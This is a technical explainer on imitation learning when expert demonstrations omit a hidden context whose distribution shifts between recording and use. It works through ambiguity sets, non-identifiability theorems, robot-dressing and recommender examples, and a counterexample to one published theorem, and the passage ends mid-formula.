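# Hidden context and covariate shift in learning from expert data

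## What expert data can leave out

Imitation learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a recommendation program, on recordings of an expert doing the same task. People use it when a skill is easier to show than to write down. Each recording contains the expert's actions and what sensors or a database captured of the situations the expert faced. Experts often also respond to factors that the recordings leave out. If such a factor is much more or less common where the agent works than in the recordings, the agent can reproduce the recordings faithfully and still do harm.

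*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) presents a physics simulator for care robots. In one task, a robot pulls the sleeve of a hospital gown up a person's left arm. The simulator can give that person one of three impairments. Tremor makes the arm's target angles flip back and forth by up to 20 degrees, weakness cuts the strength of the joints to as little as a quarter, and limited range of motion shrinks the joint limits by up to half. The robot receives the position of its own gripper and joints, the forces on the gripper, and the positions of the person's wrist, elbow and shoulder, but no reading of the impairment itself.

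*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) used this simulator to study learning from incomplete records. The expert was a trained controller with access to the patient's impairment, body size and preferences about touch, but the recordings omit all three. In one version of the expert data, 70% of patients have a tremor, compared with 20% of the patients the robot will serve, and nothing in the recordings shows this difference.

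Tennenholtz and colleagues mention that such gaps can arise from privacy constraints, production systems whose features keep changing, and information that the human expert had but nobody recorded. A hospital may remove diagnoses from its files before engineers receive them. A shopping site that starts storing customers' ages in June has no ages in its data from March. A nurse may feel a patient's arm stiffen but have no field in which to record it.

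### A decision problem with a context

The usual model for tasks of this kind is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. The agent may also receive a reward, a number that scores the step. An episode is one run from start to finish, here the dressing of one patient, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that episode. A policy gives the probability that the agent will choose each action in each state.

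A single process of this sort fits the dressing task badly, because a trembling arm and a weak arm respond differently to the same pull. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) proposed a model that adds a context, a factor that stays the same for the whole episode. A contextual Markov decision process (contextual MDP) is a family of ordinary processes, one for each context. They share states and actions, but each can have its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states.

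Hallak and colleagues argue for using a separate model for each context rather than adding the context to the state of an ordinary model. A trembling-arm state never leads to a steady-arm state within an episode, so the enlarged process would consist of disconnected parts, and separate models are more compact.

They made no assumption about how contexts arise; the environment could pick them at random or as an adversary would. Tennenholtz and colleagues add a probability distribution over contexts. Their version has these parts:

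- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of contexts $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a, x)$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$ under context $x$;
- a reward $r(s, a, x)$ between 0 and 1;
- the context distribution in use, $\rho_o$, and the distribution of the first state, $\nu(s_0 \mid x)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

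An episode begins with a draw of the context from $\rho_o$ and a draw of the first state. The agent then acts by a policy $\pi(a \mid s, x)$, which may differ from context to context. The value of the policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$v(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, x)\right].$$

This down-weighting is called discounting. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps away counts about 36% as much as an immediate one. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

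The expert data come from the same family of processes, with two differences. The contexts follow another distribution, $\rho_e$, which may or may not equal $\rho_o$. And the file keeps only the states and actions. If $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, the probability of finding a given trajectory in the file is

$$\sum_{x}\rho_e(x)\,\nu(s_0 \mid x)\prod_{t} P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,x)\,\pi_E(a_t \mid s_t, x).$$

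Summing over $x$ loses information. The expert acted on a particular $x$ each time, but the data mix all contexts together in unrecorded proportions. A context that the expert used and the data lack is a hidden context. Statisticians call it an unobserved confounder, meaning an unrecorded factor that affects both the choice of action and what follows from it.

### Disturbances that the expert did not see either

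Some factors are missing from the data because nobody observed them, not even the expert. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish these from factors that only the expert observed, using airline pricing as an example. Experts set profit margins knowing about seasons and special events that the dataset lacks. Operating costs also affect the final price, but the experts do not know them when they set the margin. Shao and colleagues model the recorded action as the expert's intended action plus noise from unobserved factors like these costs.

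An imitator should recover the seasonal knowledge, because good prices depend on it. It should also remove the cost noise, which the expert never intended and which the imitator could otherwise mistake for expertise and copy.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a physical example. A four-legged robot walks through a maze. The expert senses which way the robot's body faces, but the imitator has only a compass, which an unobserved wind deflects. In the recordings, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, so the imitator learns to turn by the compass. When the wind changes, it steers into walls. The expert used the body's orientation, but the wind is a disturbance, and asking the expert about it would not help. Both works also let their hidden factors change during an episode, whereas a context, as defined here, stays fixed.

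### Occupancy

To compare an agent with its expert one needs a summary of behaviour, and the standard one is occupancy: how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted like later rewards. For a single context,

$$d^{\pi}(s,a \mid x) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a \mid x) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a \mid x) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a \mid x) + \dots\right],$$

where $p_t(s,a \mid x)$ is the probability that an agent following the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The occupancies of all pairs add up to 1. Averaging over contexts with distribution $\rho$ gives

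$$d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s,a) = \sum_x \rho(x)\, d^{\pi}(s,a \mid x).$$

With enough recordings, we can estimate the expert's occupancy averaged over contexts, $d^{\pi_E}_{\rho_e}$, to any precision. We can't directly estimate the occupancy for each context, because the data don't label trajectories by context.

The averaged occupancy can change with the mix of patients even when the expert's skill stays the same. In a simplified version of the dressing task, the expert makes a single choice. A slow pull is right for a trembling arm and a fast pull for any other, but the recorded readings at the moment of choice look the same for all patients. If 70% of the expert's patients had a tremor, the averaged occupancy is 0.7 for slow and 0.3 for fast. If 20% had a tremor, it would be 0.2 for slow and 0.8 for fast.

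### Two ways to imitate

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write it as a search for the policy with the smallest average prediction error on the recorded pairs:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\left[\ell(\pi(s), a)\right],$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the predicted action is from the expert's. The agent does nothing in the environment during training, which makes the method cheap and safe to run. Because the file has no context column, the cloned policy cannot depend on the context. In the two-pull example a perfect clone pulls slowly 70% of the time, whoever the patient is. If the action were a continuous speed and the loss a squared error, the clone would settle on an average speed that might suit neither kind of arm.

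In distribution matching, the agent practises in the environment while a program compares its occupancy with the expert's, and training adjusts the policy until the two match. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a well-known method of this type, trains a classifier to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's, then rewards the agent for pairs that the classifier classifies as the expert's. The agent may well see each patient's context during practice, but the comparison can only involve states and actions because the expert data contain nothing else.

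Suppose the robot serves 100 patients, 20 of whom have a tremor. To match the data, it must pull slowly on 70 of the 100, so at least 50 patients with steady arms get the wrong treatment. The objective doesn't determine which 70. The robot could pull slowly on 70 of the 80 patients with steady arms and fast on everyone else, including all 20 with a tremor. It would then match the data exactly and treat 90 of the 100 patients wrongly. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone cannot in general rule out even the worst possible policy.

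Matching requires a measure of mismatch, and most methods use an *f*-divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over state-action pairs it is

$$D_f(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. If the two agree everywhere, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is zero. The choice of $f$ sets how heavily each departure counts. The table gives three common choices, together with the mismatch each assigns to a robot that treats all 100 patients correctly ($p$ = 0.2 slow, 0.8 fast) when the data hold 0.7 and 0.3.

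| Divergence | $f(t)$ | Written as a sum | Mismatch of the correct robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | $t \log t$ | $\sum p \log (p/q)$ | 0.53 |
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | $\sum (p-q)^2/q$ | 1.19 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac{1}{2}\lvert t-1\rvert$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum \lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0.50 |

The robot that fails 90 patients scores zero on all three divergences, so a better divergence would not fix this problem. The choice does matter in other ways. Total variation never exceeds 1, while the other two become infinite if the agent does something that has probability zero in the data.

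Nobody has to compute the occupancies to use these measures. An equivalent form of the definition is

$$D_f(p \,\|\, q) = \sup_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_p[g] - \mathbb{E}_q[f^*(g)],$$

where $g$ gives each state-action pair a score and $f^*$ is a fixed function derived from $f$ (its convex conjugate). Both terms are averages, so samples of the agent's behaviour and of the expert's are enough to estimate them. In practice $g$ is a neural network, trained to make the difference as large as possible.

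### Two different problems called covariate shift

In statistics, covariate shift means that the frequency of inputs changes between training and use, while the right output for each input stays the same. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, give the example of cameras that record at different rates in different rooms. The resulting data over-represents some rooms, but the expert's action in each recorded position is still right. Researchers in imitation learning also use the term for two other problems, which need separate names.

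State shift is a difference between the states or histories the expert visited and those the agent's own actions lead to. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns to stop at a yellow light from recordings of human driving. In the recordings, a driver who braked a moment ago is almost always still braking, so the previous action strongly predicts the current one. If the car brakes once by mistake, its next input includes that braking, so it brakes again and soon reaches a situation the human driver never produced. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports the same problem in language-model coding agents cloned from a stronger model, which diverged further from that model as each task went on.

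Context shift is a difference between $\rho_e$ and $\rho_o$, as with the 70% and 20% tremor shares. It needs no mistake by the agent and no long episode. Had the file included a context column, this would be covariate shift in the textbook sense, since the expert's action for a given state and a given patient is right in both places. Without the column, the only relation left to learn is the one between state and action, and that relation is itself a blend:

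$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_x P(x \mid s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s, x).$$

The weights $P(x \mid s)$ depend on $\rho_e$. Change the mix of patients and the blend changes, although the expert does not.

Remedies for state shift therefore do not correct a shift in a hidden factor. Many of them reweight the recorded states so that training concentrates on the ones the agent will meet. Tagor and colleagues point out that a shift in a hidden factor makes the relation between observation and action wrong, and that these methods only change where the learner fits that relation. In the two-pull example, 70% of the pulls in every state are still slow after reweighting. Conversely, a robot with a perfect record of every patient's impairment can still drift into positions that no demonstration covers.

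The usual safety check, testing the agent on held-out expert data, also fails to detect context shift. The held-out data comes from the same patients as the rest, with the same 70% tremor share, so a good score is evidence only about that population.

### Contexts that the data never contain

Almost all provable results in this setting depend on support coverage, the assumption that every context that can occur in use can also occur, however rarely, when the expert data are collected ($\rho_o(x) > 0$ implies $\rho_e(x) > 0$). In the formula for the recorded trajectories, the expert's behaviour in context $x$ appears only in a term multiplied by $\rho_e(x)$. If $\rho_e(x)$ is zero, the expert could do anything in that context without changing the data. Reweighting does not help, because any multiple of zero is zero. Someone may have reasons to think that the missing patients resemble the recorded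 ones, but those reasons must come from outside the data.

*Dressing in Motion* (2026), which reports trials with a real dressing robot, gives an example of such a gap. All of the demonstrations involved people who held their arms still, in varied positions. The participants in the trials moved their arms, and the robot adjusted its path as they did. It could not have learned this from examples of an expert dressing a moving arm, because there were none.

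The phrase "however rarely" assumes unlimited data. If one recording in a thousand comes from a particular context, a set of 100 recordings will contain none from that context about nine times in ten. Since the file has no context column, one cannot check coverage by looking at it. The evidence has to come from how the data were collected, such as which wards took part, which users the system served, and whom the protocol excluded.

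### Does the agent see the context, and does it receive a reward?

So far, "hidden" has meant missing from the recordings. The agent may still be able to observe the missing context when it is in use. What the data can be used for depends largely on whether it can, and on whether it receives a score for its actions.

The dressing robot may see the context but get no reward. At the bedside it has the patient's chart, so it can handle a trembling arm differently from a weak one. But it gets no feedback on whether a pull went well, so it can learn how to handle each patient's arm only from the old recordings.

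Tennenholtz and colleagues note that developers keep adding user features to recommender systems, so a live system can often use features that older expert data lack. The live system also measures whether people stay and click, so it can try an action suggested by the data, see the result for a known type of user, and drop the action if it fails.

In other cases the agent never observes the context, which is then privileged information that only the expert has. Hallak and colleagues describe a website that cannot identify its visitor because cookies are missing or several people share a tablet. The site does not observe age or gender, but it does observe clicks, which can serve as a reward. Suppose it also has records of the pages an editor picked for subscribers whose profiles the editor knew. The records contain examples of good choices but don't show which visitors they suit, so the site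 has to infer that from each visitor's behaviour.

An agent has the least information when it observes neither the context nor the reward. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) consider a self-driving car that learns from a human driver who understands more of the scene than the car's sensors capture. Events during the drive may gradually reveal what the human would have known from the start. The car can use these events only if it does not mistake its own past actions for the driver's. That mistake leads to latching, in which the car keeps repeating whatever it did first.

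## Checking whether demonstrations alone can single out a good policy

The dressing robot can read each patient's chart but gets no score for its work. Tennenholtz and colleagues also let such an agent practise in the environment. There it can learn what each action leads to in each context, and it can count how often each context comes up, which gives it $\rho_o$. It cannot observe the reward or the mix of contexts behind the expert data, $\rho_e$. Whether enough demonstrations can make up for this depends on how many different policies fit the same data.

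### An example with three states

Tennenholtz and colleagues work through a small example. Every episode starts in state A. One action leads to state B and the other to state C, and the agent then stays there. There are two contexts. In $x_1$ only B gives a reward, and in $x_2$ only C does. The expert sees the context and always goes to the state that gives the reward. The mirror policy goes to C in $x_1$ and to B in $x_2$, so it never receives a reward.

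The recordings contain trips to B and trips to C, with no contexts attached. If $\rho$ is the share of $x_1$ behind the data, the expert's occupancy is

$$d(\text{A, go to B}) = (1-\gamma)\rho, \qquad d(\text{A, go to C}) = (1-\gamma)(1-\rho),$$
$$d(\text{B}) = \gamma\rho, \qquad d(\text{C}) = \gamma(1-\rho).$$

All four numbers depend only on the share of episodes in which the expert went to B.

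Suppose the two contexts are equally common, both when the demonstrations are recorded and when the learned policy is used ($\rho_e = \rho_o = 0.5$). The expert and the mirror policy each go to B in half of the episodes. Their occupancies are identical, so more recordings would not distinguish them.

Now suppose $x_1$ has a share of 0.7 in both places. The expert goes to B in 70% of episodes, while the mirror policy would go there in 30%. The recordings show 70%, so they rule out the mirror policy. About 20 recordings can distinguish 70% from 30% with a 2 to 3% chance of error. If the shares were 51% and 49%, the same confidence would require about 10,000 recordings.

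That exclusion only works if someone knows that $\rho_e$ equals $\rho_o$. Otherwise, there are two explanations for seeing B in 70% of the recordings. Either 70% of the expert's episodes had context $x_1$ and the expert went to B in $x_1$, or only 30% had context $x_1$ and the expert went to B in $x_2$. In the second case, the rewards are reversed and the mirror policy is the right one. An agent that has never seen a reward cannot rule this out. Knowing $\rho_o$ does not help, because neither explanation involves it.

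### The ambiguity set

Tennenholtz and colleagues give a name to the collection of policies that fit the data. The ambiguity set of an expert policy $\pi_E$ contains every deterministic policy whose occupancy in use equals the occupancy in the expert data:

$$\Upsilon = \left\{\pi' \text{ deterministic} : d^{\pi'}_{\rho_o}(s,a) = d^{\pi_E}_{\rho_e}(s,a) \text{ for all } s, a\right\}.$$

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state and context. The three-state example has four such policies if we ignore actions taken after reaching B or C, which have no effect: the expert's policy, the mirror policy, "always B" and "always C". The set contains the first two with even odds in both places, but only the expert's policy with 0.7 in both places.

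The restriction to deterministic policies matters a lot. With 0.7 in both places, an agent could go to B in every $x_2$ episode and in four out of seven $x_1$ episodes. It would reach B in 30% + 40% = 70% of all episodes, a perfect match, but find the reward in only 40%. Excluding such policies can be justified, since there is always a deterministic optimal policy. But distribution matching usually trains stochastic policies, and the matching score does not penalize this one.

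The definition uses only occupancy, but whole trajectories can sometimes rule out more policies. Suppose an episode consists of two choices, the first has no effect on the second, and the two contexts are equally common. The expert goes left twice in $x_1$ and right twice in $x_2$. A policy that goes left then right in $x_1$, and right then left in $x_2$, has the same occupancy, because each choice is still left half of the time. But no recorded trajectory goes left then right, so complete trajectories rule this policy out. They can't rule out a policy that goes right twice in $x_1$ and left twice in $x_2$, because it produces the same trajectories as the expert, equally often.

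### Why the data cannot rank the policies in the set

Theorem 1 of Tennenholtz and colleagues covers the case without context shift. For any policy $\pi_0$ in the ambiguity set other than the expert's, there is a reward function that makes $\pi_0$ optimal and the expert's policy suboptimal. Both policies also produce the same ambiguity set.

The proof uses a reward that pays the agent for copying $\pi_0$:

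$$r_0(s,a,x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi_0(s,x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi_0$ earns 1 at every step. Its value is $(1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = 1$, the highest possible, since no reward exceeds 1. Any policy that departs from $\pi_0$ in a situation it reaches earns less. (We treat policies that differ only in situations that never arise as the same.) So $\pi_0$ is optimal under $r_0$ and the expert's policy is not. The second claim holds because all members of the set have the same occupancy, so it makes no difference which one we start from.

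If the true reward were $r_0$ and the expert had followed $\pi_0$, the data would have exactly the same occupancy. An agent that knows nothing about the reward therefore has no reason to prefer one member to another.

In practice, I think $r_0$ can be dismissed as contrived. Nobody designs a hospital robot to be rewarded for obeying an arbitrary rule, and a nurse would tell an engineer who asked that a trembling arm needs a slow pull, which excludes the mirror policy. The theorem still holds because the nurse's knowledge does not come from the demonstrations. Anyone who relies on that knowledge is making an assumption about the reward and should state it. The alternative reward in the three-state example is not contrived, since it only swaps the rewards for B and C.

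### Choosing at random from the set

If the data cannot rank the candidates, one option is to hedge. Under Proposition 1 of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the agent draws a policy from the ambiguity set at the start of each episode, with equal chances, and follows it to the end. Its expected value is the average value of the set. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the members are optimal, and $v^*$ is the optimal value, then

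$$v(\text{random draw}) \;\geq\; \alpha\, v^* + (1-\alpha)\min_{\pi \in \Upsilon} v(\pi).$$

Each optimal policy in the set contributes $v^*$, and each of the others contributes at least as much as the worst policy in the set. In the three-state example with even odds, the set contains one optimal policy and one that earns nothing, so the agent earns half of the optimum.

The agent has to make the draw once per episode. If it drew again at every step, it could combine the start of one plan with the end of another. Two policies might pass an obstacle on the left and on the right, and an agent that kept switching between them could walk into it. To get the same result from a single policy, one has to weight each member's action by how often that member reaches the situation:

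$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s,x) = \frac{\sum_{\pi\in\Upsilon} d^{\pi}(s,a,x)}{\sum_{\pi\in\Upsilon}\sum_{a'} d^{\pi}(s,a',x)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a,x)$ is the occupancy of state, action and context together.

The average falls below half of the optimum as more contexts are added. Suppose there are four equally common contexts and four destinations, each of which is rewarded in only one context. All 24 one-to-one assignments of destinations to contexts match the data. One of these policies is optimal, nine never succeed, and the average success rate is 25%, the same as for an agent that ignores the demonstrations and picks a destination at random. The bound in the proposition guarantees only 1/24, or about 4%, because it treats every policy short of the optimum as if it were the worst one.

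Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study imitators that never see the context. In their opening example, there are two actions and a hidden coin, and an action is rewarded when it differs from the coin. The expert sees the coin and always wins, while the imitator wins half of the time. They prove that when hidden factors can affect both rewards and transitions, there is always some environment consistent with the demonstrations in which the imitator does worse than the expert, whichever policy it uses. An agent that sees the context can in principle equal the expert, but it can also do worse than one that doesn't, because it never wins if it always picks the action that matches the coin.

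Tennenholtz and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the ambiguity set. Each round searches for a policy that matches the data and differs as much as possible from the policies already found, and the algorithm stops when a round returns a policy it already has. If the set is finite and there is no context shift, the algorithm needs as many rounds as the set has members. This guarantee is of limited help because every round requires its own optimisation and the set can be large. With ten contexts and ten destinations arranged like the four above, it has 3,628,800 members.

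### What a context shift does to matching

Under a context shift, the ambiguity set can exclude the optimal policy. In the three-state example, we hold the share of $x_1$ at 0.7 when the data are recorded, so the recordings show B in 70% of episodes, and vary its share when the policy is used. The last column of the table includes policies that act partly at random.

| Share of $x_1$ in use | Deterministic policies that match the data | Success rate of all matching policies |
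|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | the expert's policy | 40% to 100% |
| 0.5 | none | 20% to 80% |
| 0.3 | the mirror policy | 0% to 60% |

At 0.5, every agent that matches the data perfectly fails in at least a fifth of its episodes. At 0.3, the optimal policy goes to B in only 30% of episodes and looks like a poor imitation, while the mirror policy goes there in 70% and looks perfect. An agent that searches for a deterministic match will find the mirror policy and receive no reward.

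Tennenholtz and colleagues generalize this in Theorem 2. Two policies are non-identifiable if there are context distributions, one for each policy, that give them the same occupancy. A policy is catastrophic if it has the lowest value attainable in the environment. The theorem proves that if the transitions do not depend on the context and there are at least as many contexts as actions, then there are two non-identifiable policies, each of which is optimal under one reward function and catastrophic under the reward function that makes the other optimal.

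The proof relabels the contexts. Suppose there is one state, and the expert data contain three actions with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives two ways to produce these frequencies.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | action 1 | action 2 | action 3 |
| Context shares behind its data | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second policy | action 2 | action 3 | action 1 |
| Context shares behind its data | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

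Both policies choose action 1 in 50% of cases, action 2 in 30% and action 3 in 20%, but they disagree in every context. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for matching the first policy and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for the second policy. Under either reward function, one policy gets the maximum reward and the other gets zero, whatever the mix of contexts. The same construction works for any number of actions and any frequencies, as long as each action has its own context, which is why the theorem requires at least as many contexts as actions.

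If there are more contexts than actions, the original proof gives the surplus contexts zero probability in the distribution that generated the expert data. This violates support coverage if those contexts occur at deployment. An easy fix is to assign several contexts to the same action and divide that action's frequency among them. Every context then has positive probability, provided the expert takes every action at least occasionally.

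Tennenholtz and colleagues give the proof for a single state, but relabelling also works with many states if the starting state does not depend on the context either. If the second policy does in each context what the first does in the next one, and each context is also given the next one's share, the two policies produce the same distribution of complete trajectories. Studying whole trajectories, which helped in the left-and-right example, therefore does not help here.

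### How much Theorem 2 excludes

The theorem shows that such pairs of policies exist, but it does not imply that every dataset with a hidden context is useless. Some descriptions of the result are broader than the proof. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises it as a claim that, when the reward depends on the context, ignoring the shift leads to catastrophic errors and makes the problem non-identifiable. Tennenholtz and colleagues use similar wording in their introduction.

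A small change makes the three-state example a counterexample to the broad version of the claim. Suppose B gives a reward of 1 in context $x_1$ and 0.5 in context $x_2$, and C gives no reward in either. The reward depends on the context, but B is always the better choice, so the expert goes to B in every episode. If the data cover every context, an imitator that always goes to B is optimal under any context shift.

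Demonstrations can also rule out the worst actions without identifying the best ones. Suppose A has a third exit, to a state D that gives no reward, while B and C each give a reward of 1 in their own context and 0.5 in the other. The expert never goes to D. Given support coverage and an optimal expert, the agent can conclude that it doesn't need D in any context. It may still confuse B with C, but then it gets half the optimal reward instead of none.

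This suggests examining the choices that occur in every episode of a real dataset. Where the expert always made the same choice, a hidden context cannot have changed it, and copying it is safe under the same two assumptions. Where the expert's actions differ between recordings that look alike, a hidden context may be the reason, and the relabelling problem can arise. The structure of the task also matters. For example, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that every policy in the ambiguity set is optimal if the reward does not depend on the context.

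### A recommender that matched its expert and failed

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested how bad the failure can get in RecSim, a simulator for recommender systems. They used its Interest Evolution environment. *Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation* (2020) describes the goal there as keeping a user engaged for as long as possible by showing relevant items, which the user clicks or skips. The recommender chose from slates of 10 documents, and 20 numbers described each user. An optimal policy that saw all 20 numbers generated 100 expert trajectories, but the recordings omitted them. The imitator could see the numbers when it acted, but it received no reward.

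Behind the expert data, user feature $i$ (from 0 to 19) followed a Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the range from 0 to 1:

$$x_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i, 4), \qquad \alpha_i = 1.5 + \tfrac{8.5}{19}\, i.$$

The average therefore rises from about 0.27 for the first feature to about 0.71 for the last. For the users the imitator served, the experimenters changed the first parameter to

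$$\alpha_i = (1-\beta)\left(1.5 + \tfrac{8.5}{19}\, i\right) + \beta\left(10 - \tfrac{8.5}{19}\, i\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the shift. At $\beta = 0$ the two populations are the same. At $\beta = 0.5$ all 20 features have the same distribution, with an average of 0.59. At $\beta = 1$ the order is reversed, so the features that were highest among the expert's users are lowest among the imitator's.

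Without a shift, the imitator reached the optimal score. Its score fell as the shift grew, and at $\beta = 1$ it had learned a catastrophic policy, even though the imitation objective still indicated an optimal one. The same pattern appears in the three-state example, where the expert's policy matches at a share of 0.7 and the mirror policy at 0.3.

Tennenholtz and colleagues caution that neither their Beta distributions nor the simulator's original uniform distribution is necessarily realistic. They chose the Beta distributions to study severe shifts. Few real services will have users whose tastes have exactly reversed, so the experiment is better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it happens.

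Thin coverage may also have contributed. A Beta distribution gives some probability to every part of the range, so support coverage formally holds at every value of $\beta$. But at $\beta = 1$ the average user has a value of about 0.27 on the last feature, and fewer than one in 3,000 of the expert's users score that low. A dataset of 100 trajectories will almost certainly contain none of them. The experiment does not separate this effect from the relabelling problem.

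The simulation also departs from the conditions of Theorem 2. Users with different tastes click on different documents, so the transitions probably depend on the context. If so, the failure also occurs outside the case that the theorem covers.

### What a good matching score is worth

Developers often train several versions of an agent and keep the one that best matches the expert. Under a context shift, this method can select the worst version, such as the mirror policy, and more training or demonstrations would only make it do so more consistently.

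Measures of imitation can also mislead for other reasons. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four types of policy to pick up a ball with a cheap robot arm and drop it in a basket, then compared their errors on held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 trials on the real arm. The type with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of its trials the arm never left its rest position.

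The failures came from an idle period at the start of the demonstrations, before the operator moved, not from hidden context. When Cowling cut this period from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70 in the versions he compared. The held-out error did not reveal this problem because the operator always moved eventually, so no held-out demonstration showed an arm that stayed still. The odd ranking of the policies by held-out error came partly from scoring them over different numbers of steps. But two policies scored over the same number of steps had almost equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials, respectively.

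Cowling found the problem because he watched the arm and recorded whether the ball reached the basket. The recommender's developers would likewise have needed to look at what users did, since the matching score stayed good throughout. A little outcome data can be more useful than many extra demonstrations. In the three-state example, one visit to B in context $x_1$ with the reward visible would show which of the two policies is right.

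## Assumptions that make imitation possible under a context shift

Theorem 2 covers tasks where the context changes the reward but not the transitions, and it allows a context shift of any size. Many real tasks differ on at least one of these points. For example, every patient may want the same outcome, or a hospital may know that its mix of patients has barely changed. Demonstrations can then be enough for an agent that sees the context when it acts and practises in the environment, even without receiving a reward.

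### Rewards that do not depend on the context

Theorem 3 of Tennenholtz and colleagues states that if the reward does not depend on the context and support coverage holds, every policy in the ambiguity set (the deterministic policies that match the data) is optimal. The dressing robot's task meets the reward condition if its score depends only on where the sleeve ends up. An impairment changes how the arm responds to a pull, but a sleeve at the shoulder gets the same score whether or not the arm trembles.

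The intuition is that the value of a policy now depends only on its averaged occupancy:

$$v_{\rho}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy have the same expected return, even if they behave differently in individual contexts. The mirror policy was a problem only because a trip to B was rewarded in one context and not in the other. The formula also holds for policies that act partly at random.

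Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a four-room maze on a 15-by-15 grid. The agent moves left, right, up or down, and an episode ends when it reaches a goal, worth +1, or a mine, worth −1. The state is the agent's position, and the context is the wall layout and the positions of the goal and the mine. The expert saw the full context, but the demonstration data omitted the wall layout. The researchers then trained imitators with the usual mix of wall layouts and with a shifted mix, keeping the distribution of goals and mines the same. Averaged over five runs, the imitators did about equally well with both mixes.

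The imitator needs to know where the walls are to cross the maze, but it observes them when it acts, so the demonstrations only have to show where to end up. For the theorem to apply, we have to count the positions of the goal and the mine as part of the recorded state, because the reward depends on them.

### A gap in the proof

Theorem 3 is false as stated. Its proof takes a policy $\pi_0$ that matches the data and follows this chain:

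$$v_{\rho_o}(\pi_0) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_0}_{\rho_o}(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_E}_{\rho_e}(s,a)\, r(s,a) = v_{\rho_e}(\pi_E) = \max_{\pi} v_{\rho_e}(\pi).$$

Every step in this chain is correct. In use, $\pi_0$ gets exactly the reward that the expert got during recording, and no policy could have got more with the expert's patients. The proof's next two conclusions are that $\pi_0$ is optimal for the expert's patients and, therefore, for the patients in use. The first doesn't follow, because the chain compares the reward $\pi_0$ gets with the patients in use to the best possible reward with the expert's patients.

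A small counterexample, which is not in the paper, shows that this invalidates the theorem as well as the proof. Every episode starts in state A, where an action leads to either G or L, and the agent then stays there. In all three contexts, each step in G gives a reward of 1 and each step in L gives 0. Every context occurs both when the data are collected and when the learned policy is used.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
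|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ leads to | G | G | L |
| Action $b$ leads to | L | L | L |
| Expert's choice | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ |
| Share behind the expert data ($\rho_e$) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Share in use ($\rho_o$) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Choice of the matching policy | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ |

The expert chose $a$ in half of the recordings and reached G in the same half. In use, the policy in the last row also chooses $a$ in half of the episodes and reaches G whenever it does, so it matches the expert's occupancy exactly. Its value is $0.5\gamma$. The expert's own policy would reach G in contexts 1 and 2, which now make up 90% of episodes, and earn $0.9\gamma$, but it reaches G too often to be in the ambiguity set. If we ignore actions taken after reaching G or L, the policy in the last row is the only member of the set, and it never reaches G in context 2.

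### The corrected statement

Let $v^*_{\rho}$ be the optimal value when contexts follow the distribution $\rho$. If the expert was optimal and the reward does not depend on the context, the chain above proves that every matching policy loses

$$v^*_{\rho_o} - v^*_{\rho_e} = \sum_x \left(\rho_o(x) - \rho_e(x)\right) v^*(x),$$

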